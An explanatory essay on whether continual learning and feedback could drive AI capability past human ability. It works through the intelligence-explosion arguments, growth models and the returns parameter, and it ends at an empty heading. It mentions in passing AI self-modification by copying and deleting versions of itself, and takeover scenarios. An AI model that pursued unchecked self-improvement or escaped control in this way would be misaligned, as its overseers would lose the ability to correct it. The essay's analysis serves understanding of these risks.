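# Could an AI with perfect memory and unlimited learning outgrow human ability, and what would limit it?

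## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems get most of their abilities by learning from data. A computer can keep learning without sleep, it does not grow old, and its storage need not fade. Its owners can also copy it, with everything it has learned, onto a second machine. Many people conclude that such a machine must go on learning without limit, and that its capability (the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do) must therefore grow exponentially and leave human ability far behind.

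In his introduction to Ramez Naam's sceptical reply, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith describes belief in runaway growth, or a "fast takeoff", as widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs too. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI that at least matches the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said it would take at least the better part of a decade.

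Passing human ability is different from growing exponentially. A machine could overtake every human expert while improving at a steady, modest rate.

### Four claims inside one argument

The popular argument sounds like a single step, from "it never stops" to "it explodes". It contains at least four claims:

1. The machine keeps what it learns (the memory claim).
2. It learns more in a day than a person does (the speed claim).
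3. More learning yields more capability (the capability claim).
4. More capability speeds up further learning (the feedback claim).

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. Training an AI system on new material can erase its older skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. When that happens, the memory claim is false, however fast the machine reads. The speed claim depends on what counts as learning, since a machine might read a million pages a day but learn less from each page than a student would.

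Ordinary computers show that a machine can surpass people at memory without surpassing human ability in general. Smith observes in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026) that a century ago people would probably have counted memorising and calculating as part of intelligence. Then computers beat everybody at both, and people stopped calling those skills intelligence because the machines were powerful but very narrow.

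Many useful systems have no feedback. For example, a better weather-forecasting model does little to speed up the training of the next one, because the pace depends on engineers and chips.

### Kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the time it takes to double stays constant. When growth is faster than exponential, the doubling time shrinks.

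The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes an example of shrinking doubling times from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, computing speed doubles for every two years of design work, and the designers are machines that run on the chips they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and then three months. (Yudkowsky wrote this in 1996 and has since marked the article obsolete.) The table compares this process with the two slower kinds of growth. All three start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

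| Year | Linear: adds 0.5 a year | Exponential: doubles every two years | Faster than exponential: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | – |

The last column breaks off because its doubling times of two years, one year, six months and so on never add up to more than four years, so infinitely many doublings would have to happen within four years. Mathematicians call the point where the quantity would become infinite a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Those who use such models expect them to stop fitting before then, perhaps after a very large rise.

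Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity. Suppose successive doublings take two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on, with the nth doubling taking 2/n years. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the total time has no upper limit, so capability eventually exceeds any exponential while remaining finite on every date.

In everyday use "exponential" often means little more than "very fast", and some well-known accounts of accelerating progress describe something steeper than exponential growth. Tim Urban (2015), in the widely read popular essay *The AI Revolution*, asked how many years ahead a person would have to travel to die of shock at what he saw. His answers were over 100,000 years for a hunter-gatherer, about 12,000 after the invention of farming, and a couple of hundred for somebody from 1750. These intervals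 shrink, whereas exponential growth would keep them constant. The figures are based on an imagined reaction, so they illustrate the idea but are not measurements. Urban follows the futurist Ray Kurzweil in applying the feedback claim to whole societies, arguing that more advanced societies progress faster because they are more advanced.

A claim of exponential growth needs to name the quantity that grows. A test score with a ceiling of 100% cannot grow exponentially, but the length of the tasks a system can finish might. Chalmers concedes that for any scale of intelligence on which the explosion argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. The quantity therefore also has to be one that people have some independent reason to care about.

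### Why only feedback makes growth compound

Suppose a machine learns 1,000 units of something every day, a thousand times a person's rate, and neither of them forgets anything. After ten years the machine holds 3.65 million units and the person holds 3,650. The machine is far ahead, but by the same ratio as on the first day. Each doubling also takes longer than the last. The machine's total doubles during the second year, then takes two more years to double again, then four, then eight. Perfect memory prevents losses from the total. Working through the night speeds up learning, and so does running many copies if they can pool what they learn, but the total still grows linearly.

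A second machine starts with 1,000 units and each day adds 0.1% of what it already holds. On its first day it learns one unit, the same as the person. After ten years it has about 38,000, roughly a hundredth of what the fast machine has. It overtakes the fast machine after about 25 years, and by year thirty it holds five times as much. It catches up because its rate of learning depends on how much it has already learned, and only the feedback claim, of the four, involves this dependence.

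Capability need not rise in step with learning. The last fact needed to solve a problem can add more capability than the hundred before it. A run of such facts would make capability grow at an increasing rate without any feedback, even though the machine was still learning 1,000 units a day. That acceleration would come from the subject matter, and would last only as long as the subject had more such facts to learn.

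Feedback can be mild, as when knowing some of a subject makes the rest easier for a person to learn. People who expect an intelligence explosion have in mind a stronger form, in which AI does AI research. They call this recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Yudkowsky, who meant self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve as well as its performance on tasks. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), research agents already produce faster training code, but the research process behind that code doesn't become more efficient, and further progress then takes more and more human effort.

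*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a self-improvement loop can run through AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computing hardware together. The "self" therefore does not have to be one program rewriting its own code. The paper also cautions that more AI involvement in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained loop. Such a loop might produce an intelligence explosion, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Their definition does not require anything to become infinite or progress to follow a particular curve.

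### Where the argument comes from

In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, gave the feedback argument its usual form in 1965. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely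 than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did. His argument does not rely on perfect recall or freedom from sleep. In organism.earth's collection of his quotations, Good says machines are faster and more accurate at routine calculation but leaves imagination to people. He also values meaning because it makes long-term recall more efficient, which is different from wanting a machine to store everything.

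Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called what would follow an "exponential runaway", though the process he described, in which each new intelligence creates a better one in less time, is if anything faster than exponential. He also saw that speed alone might not be enough, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand dog years, would ever reach a human insight. Chalmers later divided the argument into premises that a critic could attack one at a time. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that, if so, there will soon be "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that, if there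 is AI+, there will soon be "AI++", which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise assumes there are no "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to proceed.

Chalmers thought the step from AI+ to AI++ rested on a crucial assumption he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis specifies the strength of the feedback, which determines the outcome. He considers a case in which a 10% gain in one generation yields only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, but the series levels off about 21% above its starting point. He replied that small differences in design ability among humans seem to have had very large results. His example was that Turing's ability gave the world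 the computer, while an average person's would have produced nothing important. That is an analogy from a single species, and Chalmers claims only a prima facie case. He did show that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. It needs some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a link from that capacity to others that people care about. He left open how strong such links are.

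None of these writers was describing a particular machine. The debate now centres on language models, which learn quite differently from the way people commonly imagine.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program feeds the network enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, cut into words and pieces of words. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The program compares these probabilities with the piece that actually came next, works out how to adjust each weight slightly to make that piece more likely, and makes all the adjustments at once. It repeats this over trillions of pieces.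 The network ends up with grammar, facts and some skill at reasoning spread across its weights. It can reproduce some passages word for word, but it does not keep a separate copy of the text it was trained on.

The next stage usually includes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task whose result a program can score, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a piece of code that must pass a test. When an attempt succeeds, developers treat the text that led to it as a desirable pattern and adjust the model to produce more text like it, as Eryk Salvaggio (2026) explains in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. According to Chan and colleagues, recent progress in mathematics and coding has come largely from this kind of practice, and current training runs can last three months or more. Salvaggio's doubt about the capability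 claim is that skill at tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to the abilities that research requires.

Learning usually stops when the main training ends. The developer fixes the weights and releases the model. The model can still use the text it is given, up to a limit called the context window, and a product built on it may save notes and show them to the model later, but neither changes the weights. Such a model lacks what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience after the main training without losing what it learned before.

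A new round of training can change the weights, and the developer may include records of the old model's work in the training data. So if today's language models speed up their own improvement, they do it mainly by helping the developer build the next model sooner.

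## The case that a machine can learn far faster than a person

Several writers argue that digital machines can learn far faster than people, although retraining a language model can take months and its weights stay fixed between retrainings. Most of their reasons concern computers in general, so they would apply to almost any program that learns.

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Kaj Sotala, 2012) gives one of the fuller lists of advantages a digital mind could have over a person. Better hardware could let it think faster and about more things at once, and access to its own code could let it improve itself. It could also have co-operative advantages, such as copying itself, sharing skills and working with others without rivalry. The list also includes human handicaps, such as the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Sotala wrote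 before today's language models existed and had in mind hypothetical systems, including "uploads", which are human minds moved onto a computer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways in which a mind could outclass ours:

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example, quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, is an emulated brain running at 10,000 times the normal speed, which could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.
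- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. As Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, explains, Bostrom compares the difference to the one between people and animals, which never reach human abilities however intensely people train them.

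Extra hours of study would not close a gap in quality. But according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the book, Bostrom thinks each of the three kinds could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast mind might spend its time designing a smarter one.

### Running time, speed and copies

A machine's simplest advantage is running time. A machine that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 times the standard 40-hour working week. But people also learn outside work. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 hours a week, and the machine runs only 1.5 times as long as that.

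People also get tired and bored. Sotala passes on a suggestion to save a copy of an uploaded mind while it is rested and return to that copy whenever the running version tires. Each restart would erase whatever the tired version had learned since the save, so this suits routine work better than study. An AI built from scratch might never need boredom or fatigue.

The next advantage is serial speed, how quickly a mind can take one step after another. Sotala notes that a mind just 10% faster than its rival gains more than an extra month every year. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues for a much larger gap. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if reproducing one firing took 1,000 transistor operations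 in a row, a machine running at a billion operations a second could reproduce a million firings a second, 10,000 times the rate of those neurons.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a point about what physics allows, not as a prediction of how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. The calculation also assumes somebody knows which operations amount to thinking. Pocket calculators, for example, became faster than people at arithmetic because engineers knew exactly which steps arithmetic requires.

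The owner of a digital mind could also copy it quickly, and would pay only for the hardware to run the copy. By contrast, Sotala notes that raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and that a person may need close to three decades before doing productive work.

Hardware limits how many copies of itself a mind could run. Sotala estimated the number for hijacked personal computers. His figures imply about 350,000 machines, each a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012, and a mind that needs ten trillion operations a second. Those machines would run 12,000 copies, or one for every 29 computers. Nobody knew how much computing power such a mind would need, and if it needed a hundred times as much, the same machines would run only 120 copies.

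The three advantages multiply. In the table, the tenfold speed and the 10,000 copies are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| | Multiplied by | Working hours in a week |
|---|---|---|
| One employee | – | 40 |
| One machine running day and night | 4.2 | 168 |
| The same machine at ten times human speed | 10 | 1,680 |
| 10,000 copies of it | 10,000 | 16,800,000 |

Together, the copies work 420,000 times as many hours as the employee, so in one week they work as many hours as one person would in about 8,000 years of full-time employment.

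Together, these factors amount to nearly 19 doublings in the rate of work, but each raises it only once. For example, a machine that already runs 168 hours a week cannot add more hours.

Machines can keep getting faster and running in more copies if chips get better and more plentiful. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the advantages of digital minds to widen as computing power grows. But this growth comes from the supply of computing power, so it is exponential only if that supply grows exponentially. The machines' own work might speed up the supply, but that again relies on the feedback claim.

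### Mortal and immortal computation

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, makes a different argument, about how knowledge passes from one mind to another. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), he explains that a brain learns by changing the strengths of the connections between its neurons. The weights in an artificial network correspond to those strengths.

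Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* compares two kinds of hardware that a learning system could run on. Digital hardware needs a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it lets exactly the same model run on different machines. The abstract of his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, on the University of Bristol's website, describes such systems as immortal because they can survive the total destruction of their hardware as long as someone has stored the connection strengths. If a data centre burned down, its owner could load the saved weights elsewhere and lose only what the model had learned since the last save.

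The alternative is analog hardware, whose signals vary continuously instead of representing exact zeros and ones. It can run on very little power, but no two pieces behave exactly alike. A system can learn to exploit the quirks of its own circuits, but its connection strengths are then of little use on other circuits. Hinton calls this mortal computation because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A newer machine can learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs, which he describes as "slow and painful". Human teachers also can't copy connection strengths from their brains into a pupil's, so they have to talk, demonstrate and correct until the pupil's brain develops its own strengths that produce similar answers.

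Saved weights also make experiments safer. A developer can alter a copy, test it, and return to the original if the change does harm. Sotala imagines a mind making thousands or even millions of altered copies of itself and deleting those that show no improvement.

Improving a model by editing it directly is hard because a skill may depend on weights scattered across the network, and those weights may serve other skills too. Sotala says minds could share skills as self-contained modules only "to the extent that skills can be modularized". He also concedes that most of the advantages he describes, apart from those based on hardware or copying, depend on minds being easy enough to modify. Backups avoid this problem, but storing everything doesn't ensure that a model learns well.

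### How copies pool what they learn

Immortality matters to Hinton's argument mainly because it allows many copies of one model to learn at the same time. He described the procedure on a podcast, in a passage reproduced in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*:

1. Many copies of the same model run on different hardware.
2. Each copy receives different data.
3. Each copy works out how to change its weights so as to absorb what it has just seen.
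4. The copies exchange these proposed changes, and every copy applies the average.

The copies then match again and can start another round. Suppose three copies would change one weight by +0.03, +0.01 and −0.01. The average is +0.01, so all three make that change. Each copy is now partly shaped by data that only the other two processed.

Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits in this way. He has estimated elsewhere that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits. A trillion bits would therefore fill ten billion sentences, and a person who spoke one every five seconds would need about 1,600 years to say them. The comparison overstates the machine's lead, because each bit exchanged doesn't necessarily add a bit of new knowledge. Many of the weight changes will be tiny adjustments to things the copies already do well.

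This is the best-supported part of the case, because developers already train large models in much this way. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini "can learn thousands of times more than any one person". No person could read all the text used to train one of these models. But Hinton is comparing the machine with a single person, and people also pool knowledge through books, schools and firms.

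Hinton has compared copies of an AI to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. A column on the Korean news site OhmyNews, *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), objects that released language models do not learn in real time, even if saved conversations make it look as though they do. This is true of the usual chatbot, so Hinton's comparison fits a training run much better than it fits thousands of chatbots talking to the public.

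The columnist also asks what happens when one server's data would raise a weight and another's would lower it. Averaging resolves the conflict, as with the three copies above, though not always well. Another objection is that communication delays make it impractical to keep tens of thousands of copies synchronized. This is a serious problem for servers scattered around the world and busy with customers. But during training, developers can put the machines close together, connect them with very fast links and make each copy wait for the others before the next round.

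Averaging dilutes what only one copy learns, a weakness that Hinton's picture of 10,000 people does not show. Suppose one copy in 10,000 encounters a new fact and would raise a certain weight by 0.1, while the other copies would leave it unchanged. The average change is 0.00001, so the fact has almost no effect on any copy. The developer can compensate by making every step larger, but steps that are too large make training unstable. A fact spreads well when many copies encounter it, or when the same copy encounters it many times.

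The copies must also stay nearly alike. If two of them train separately for a long time, one may come to use a group of connections for grammar while the other uses the same group for arithmetic. Averaging their weights may then produce a network that is bad at both. The copies therefore have to average their weights often, and Hinton's method cannot merge just any two AI systems that know different things.

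Hinton also favours digital machines because they can use backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error to find how each weight should change. He says it scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. It is less clear whether brains have something equally good. *Predictive coding has been unified with backpropagation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, covers a more brain-like method that can reach the same result. One commenter warns that this holds only for a single digital version of one model of the brain, and another thinks the method is so inefficient that brains probably do not use it. Even if brains had an excellent learning rule, Hinton's point about sharing weights would still hold, because people could not copy the results from one brain to another.

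### Why extra hours bring less than proportional learning

The 420,000 figure is a number of hours worked. It would measure learning only if the copies could divide the work perfectly, without duplication.

Some work has to happen in order. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction *f* of a job can be divided among *n* processors and the rest cannot, the job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). Suppose that 95% of a research project can be divided among the 10,000 copies, and each step in the other 5% needs the result of the one before. The copies then finish the project only about 20 times as fast as one machine. With the factors for running time and speed included, the total falls from 420,000 to about 840. If only 1% of the work has to happen in order, the total is about 4,160.

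Sotala also gives the standard reply, from the computer scientist John Gustafson, that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems. Ten thousand copies may not finish one project 10,000 times sooner, but they could study 10,000 subjects at once. How useful the copies are therefore depends on whether the goal is breadth or a single difficult result. The reading group's notes in *Superintelligence 5* give a similar example of searching the internet for one fact. A person working at ten times the speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one person would.

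Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If ten researchers each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If all ten think in exactly the same way, they succeed or fail together, and the probability stays at 10%. Copies of a language model vary somewhat because they usually choose their words with some randomness, but they still share whatever misconceptions training gave them. Developers can reduce the repetition by giving the copies different tasks, data or instructions, but this also removes some of the sameness that makes weights easy to share.

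The history of science gives some idea of what adding many more minds to research would do. One commenter in the reading group used four lists of significant advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He blamed poor organisation, since nobody can read or even notice most of what other scientists publish. AI copies that share weights might have less of this problem. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, thought that earlier scientists had simply made the easy discoveries, and said that each of his own experiments had been far more complicated than the last. More copies would not do much to solve that problem. The counts are weak evidence, because people who list the great advances of each era may pick a similar number however much science gets done.

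Practice also needs feedback. Sotala cites a comparison by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which experts perform well in professions such as weather forecasting and chess but not in ones such as stockbroking and clinical psychology. Forecasters face the same kind of task every day and soon find out whether they were right. Where feedback is poor, Sotala says, people with long experience may be little better than novices. A machine that practised such a job for the equivalent of 8,000 years could go on repeating its errors.

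The ability to take in vast amounts of information may leave a machine worse than a person at finding the simple idea that explains it. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who compares how much a mind can process internally with how much it can take in and send out. People think a great deal but can communicate very little at a time. In his view, this forces them to form simple, coarse models of the world, while a machine that can exchange far more data may never need such models and so may not learn to build them. This account of how abstraction arises is a conjecture.

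## The case that faster learning feeds on itself

Running all night, thinking faster and working in many copies each give a machine a one-time increase in its rate of learning. The modern argument for an intelligence explosion is that AI could keep raising that rate by doing research on AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Ord notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have modelled the same feedback. Eth and Davidson's argument starts from the point when AI can do every task in AI software research. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and the tools built around a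 model.

On that day the developer would have a very large workforce, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the hardware needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues calculate that if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computers could already sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

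That proviso may fail, because an early system might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson raise this problem and reply that each copy would soon need less computing. They estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months. At that pace, closing a thousandfold gap would take about five years, so it would close soon only if research had already sped up.

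Replacing thousands of people with millions of copies would also be a single jump in effort. Eth and Davidson guess that it might cut the doubling time from six months to a month or two. Chan and colleagues argue that such a jump could matter because they expect AI progress would slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. This is only suggestive, since losing nine-tenths of researchers could easily slow progress more than having ten times as many would speed it up. Even if the jump did matter, an explosion in the strict sense would require the pace to keep rising afterwards.

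### Software, chip technology and chip production

AI can improve AI by more than one route. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops:

- In the **software loop**, AI finds better algorithms, better training data and better ways of using a trained model.
- In the **chip technology loop**, AI designs better chips and better processes for making them, so that the same number of factories supplies more computing power.
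- In the **chip production loop**, AI and robots make more chips, which includes mining the materials and building the factories.

The table gives their estimates of each loop's room for growth, measured in effective compute. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone would keep accelerating | Possible gain before physical limits |
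|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new leading model | About 50% | A trillion times |
| Chip technology | Many months to change the factories and print a large stock of new chips | About 65% | A million times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | 100,000 times with energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the software and chip technology loops together, and about 90% for all three loops. They call these estimates, which are judgements based partly on historical returns to research, very rough. The estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

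The slowest loop gets the best odds because it depends least on new ideas. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as many, and any improvement in their design can make that growth accelerate. The software loop depends entirely on new ideas, and good ones may run out. Raw materials could run short too, but Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has more than made up for past scarcities.

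They expect the software loop to start first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can study and record how their own staff do it. Chip engineering would follow, because its engineers often pass on specialised knowledge from master to apprentice, work for other companies, and have to run their experiments in the physical world. Production would come last, because robotics has advanced more slowly than other parts of AI.

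One loop could therefore take over when another stalls. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software rapidly improves by a factor of about a thousand and then stalls, and growth resumes years later through chips and factories. In another, neither software nor chip design is enough, and growth accelerates only when robots expand the whole industry. A weak software loop would thus delay an explosion without ruling it out. Davidson and colleagues now think a fast takeoff, which Bostrom defined as AI passing from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, is very unlikely because training takes months and computing power is limited.

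Judging by recent models, Davidson and colleagues equate a thousandfold rise in effective compute with one jump in capability like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The software loop's trillionfold gain would then amount to only four such jumps.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Eth and Davidson explain the growth condition with a toy model. In it, one AI researcher runs on a fixed amount of hardware and writes one paper a month. The ideas in two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers.

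Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which the two researchers need three months to write. If the doubling after that takes 18, the four researchers then available need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last, a slowdown that Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle".

Now suppose the number of papers needed rises from two to only three, and then to four and a half. The doublings take two months, then one and a half, then a little over one. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total.

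The returns parameter, *r*, expresses this balance as a single number. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort ever spent on it. If *S* is software efficiency and *R* is the amount of research done each month, the definition leads to this equation:

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *R* ÷ *S*^(1/*r*)

Here *k* is a constant. More research raises the growth rate. Dividing by *S*^(1/*r*) accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which happens faster when *r* is lower. This divisor follows from the definition of *r*, which makes the total effort so far proportional to *S*^(1/*r*). A month's research therefore brings less growth when more research has already been done.

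While people do the research, *R* depends on how many researchers companies hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, *R* rises in proportion to *S*, because doubling the efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. Putting *S* in place of *R*, with a new constant *c*, gives:

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *S*^(1 − 1/*r*)

If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If *r* is 1, the exponent is zero and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows.

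The same reasoning gives the length of each doubling. Each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but the workforce is twice as large. At *r* = 1.5, the research needed rises by a factor of 1.59, so each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last. At *r* = 0.7, it rises by a factor of 2.69, so each doubling takes 1.35 times as long. The next table shows how many months it takes to reach a given level of efficiency if the first doubling takes 12 months.

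| Efficiency multiplied by | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 28 | 24 | 22 |
| 8 | 50 | 36 | 29 |
| 32 | 119 | 60 | 40 |
| 1,024 | 642 | 120 | 52 |
| About a million | About 13,200 | 240 | 58 |

In the last column, all the doublings together take 12 ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 58 months. The three columns stay close for the first two years, so it would be hard to tell them apart from early measurements. If a thousandfold gain brings a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then at *r* = 1.5 the first jump takes 52 months and the second takes about five. At *r* = 1, each jump takes ten years. At *r* = 0.7, the first takes 53 years and the second takes more than a thousand.

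Progress can still be fast for a while if *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which efficiency first doubles in one month. At *r* = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They very roughly compare this to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, but AI systems would already be extremely capable when it happened.

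An *r* of exactly 1 would be a remarkable coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might still keep growth close to that line by restricting research when progress seemed too fast and easing restrictions when it seemed too slow, as happened with COVID lockdowns.

The table assumes that ten researchers get as much done in one month as one researcher does in ten. Real researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". This effect brings every path closer to the exponential one. If doubling the workforce made progress only 1.41 times as fast, with *r* still at 1.5, each doubling would take 0.89 times as long as the last, and the series would end after about 110 months instead of 58. Eth and Davidson expect the effect to be weaker for AI systems, which can share databases and copy themselves after agreeing on a plan.

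Most estimates of *r* from past research are above 1, but Ho and Whitfill (2025) warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and models behind such estimates are flawed.

### The time for one trip round the loop

Software can't keep doubling in efficiency forever on a fixed stock of hardware. As Eth and Davidson point out, the hardware can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them must be the best. As software approaches that limit, *r* has to fall to zero. But the limit may be distant. Davidson and colleagues allow for a trillionfold gain in software, which is about 40 doublings, and at *r* = 1.5 the fortieth would take about an hour.

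The equation leaves out a delay that matters long before then. It assumes that each small improvement immediately helps to produce the next, but researchers first have to find the improvement, build it into a system, test it and put the new system to work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that growth can approach a vertical line only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

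Suppose every trip around the loop takes three months, which allows 19 trips in 58 months. Each trip multiplies efficiency by a finite number, so efficiency is still finite at the end, however large those numbers are. The same holds if trips get shorter but always take at least a day. Reaching a singularity would require infinitely many trips within a finite period.

Growth can still be faster than exponential when each trip around the loop takes a fixed time. Suppose each trip takes three months, and successive trips multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Efficiency then rises about a thousandfold in the first year and 67 million-fold in the second. Ord considers this kind of growth much more likely than a singularity once a model includes the time each trip takes.

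He says a singularity occurs if all the trips together take a finite amount of time and their total gain grows without limit. Trips that halve in length each time meet the first condition, but trips of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on shrink too slowly for their total time to be finite.

Ord compares two loops to show how much depends on time. In the first, the *n*th trip takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability, *A*, by 2^*A*. If *A* starts at 1, it rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth trip, about two years and one month in, it is a number 620 digits long. Even so, this loop has no singularity. In the second, the *n*th trip takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. This loop does have a singularity, but only after about a century. Whether the mathematics has a singularity is therefore a poor guide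 to how soon anyone should worry. Ord notes that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, society would face ten years of progress every year.

He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Some parts of the loop, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around a model, are quick, but he expects their benefits to run out unless the model itself improves. If generation time settles at a minimum and each trip around the loop multiplies capability by the same factor, capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth becomes faster than exponential as AI shortens the loop, then exponential again at a much higher rate, until capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

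Eth and Davidson give a partial answer in a summary on the forum LessWrong. Better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, so AI researchers might keep shortening them. Developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and find it unclear how far either can go.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses a separate model, also identifies the length of the development cycle as a limit once research is moving fast. It adds that companies that share improvements could together form a self-amplifying loop even if none had one alone. Measurements from inside a single company could miss such a loop.

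### What has to be true before the loop can run

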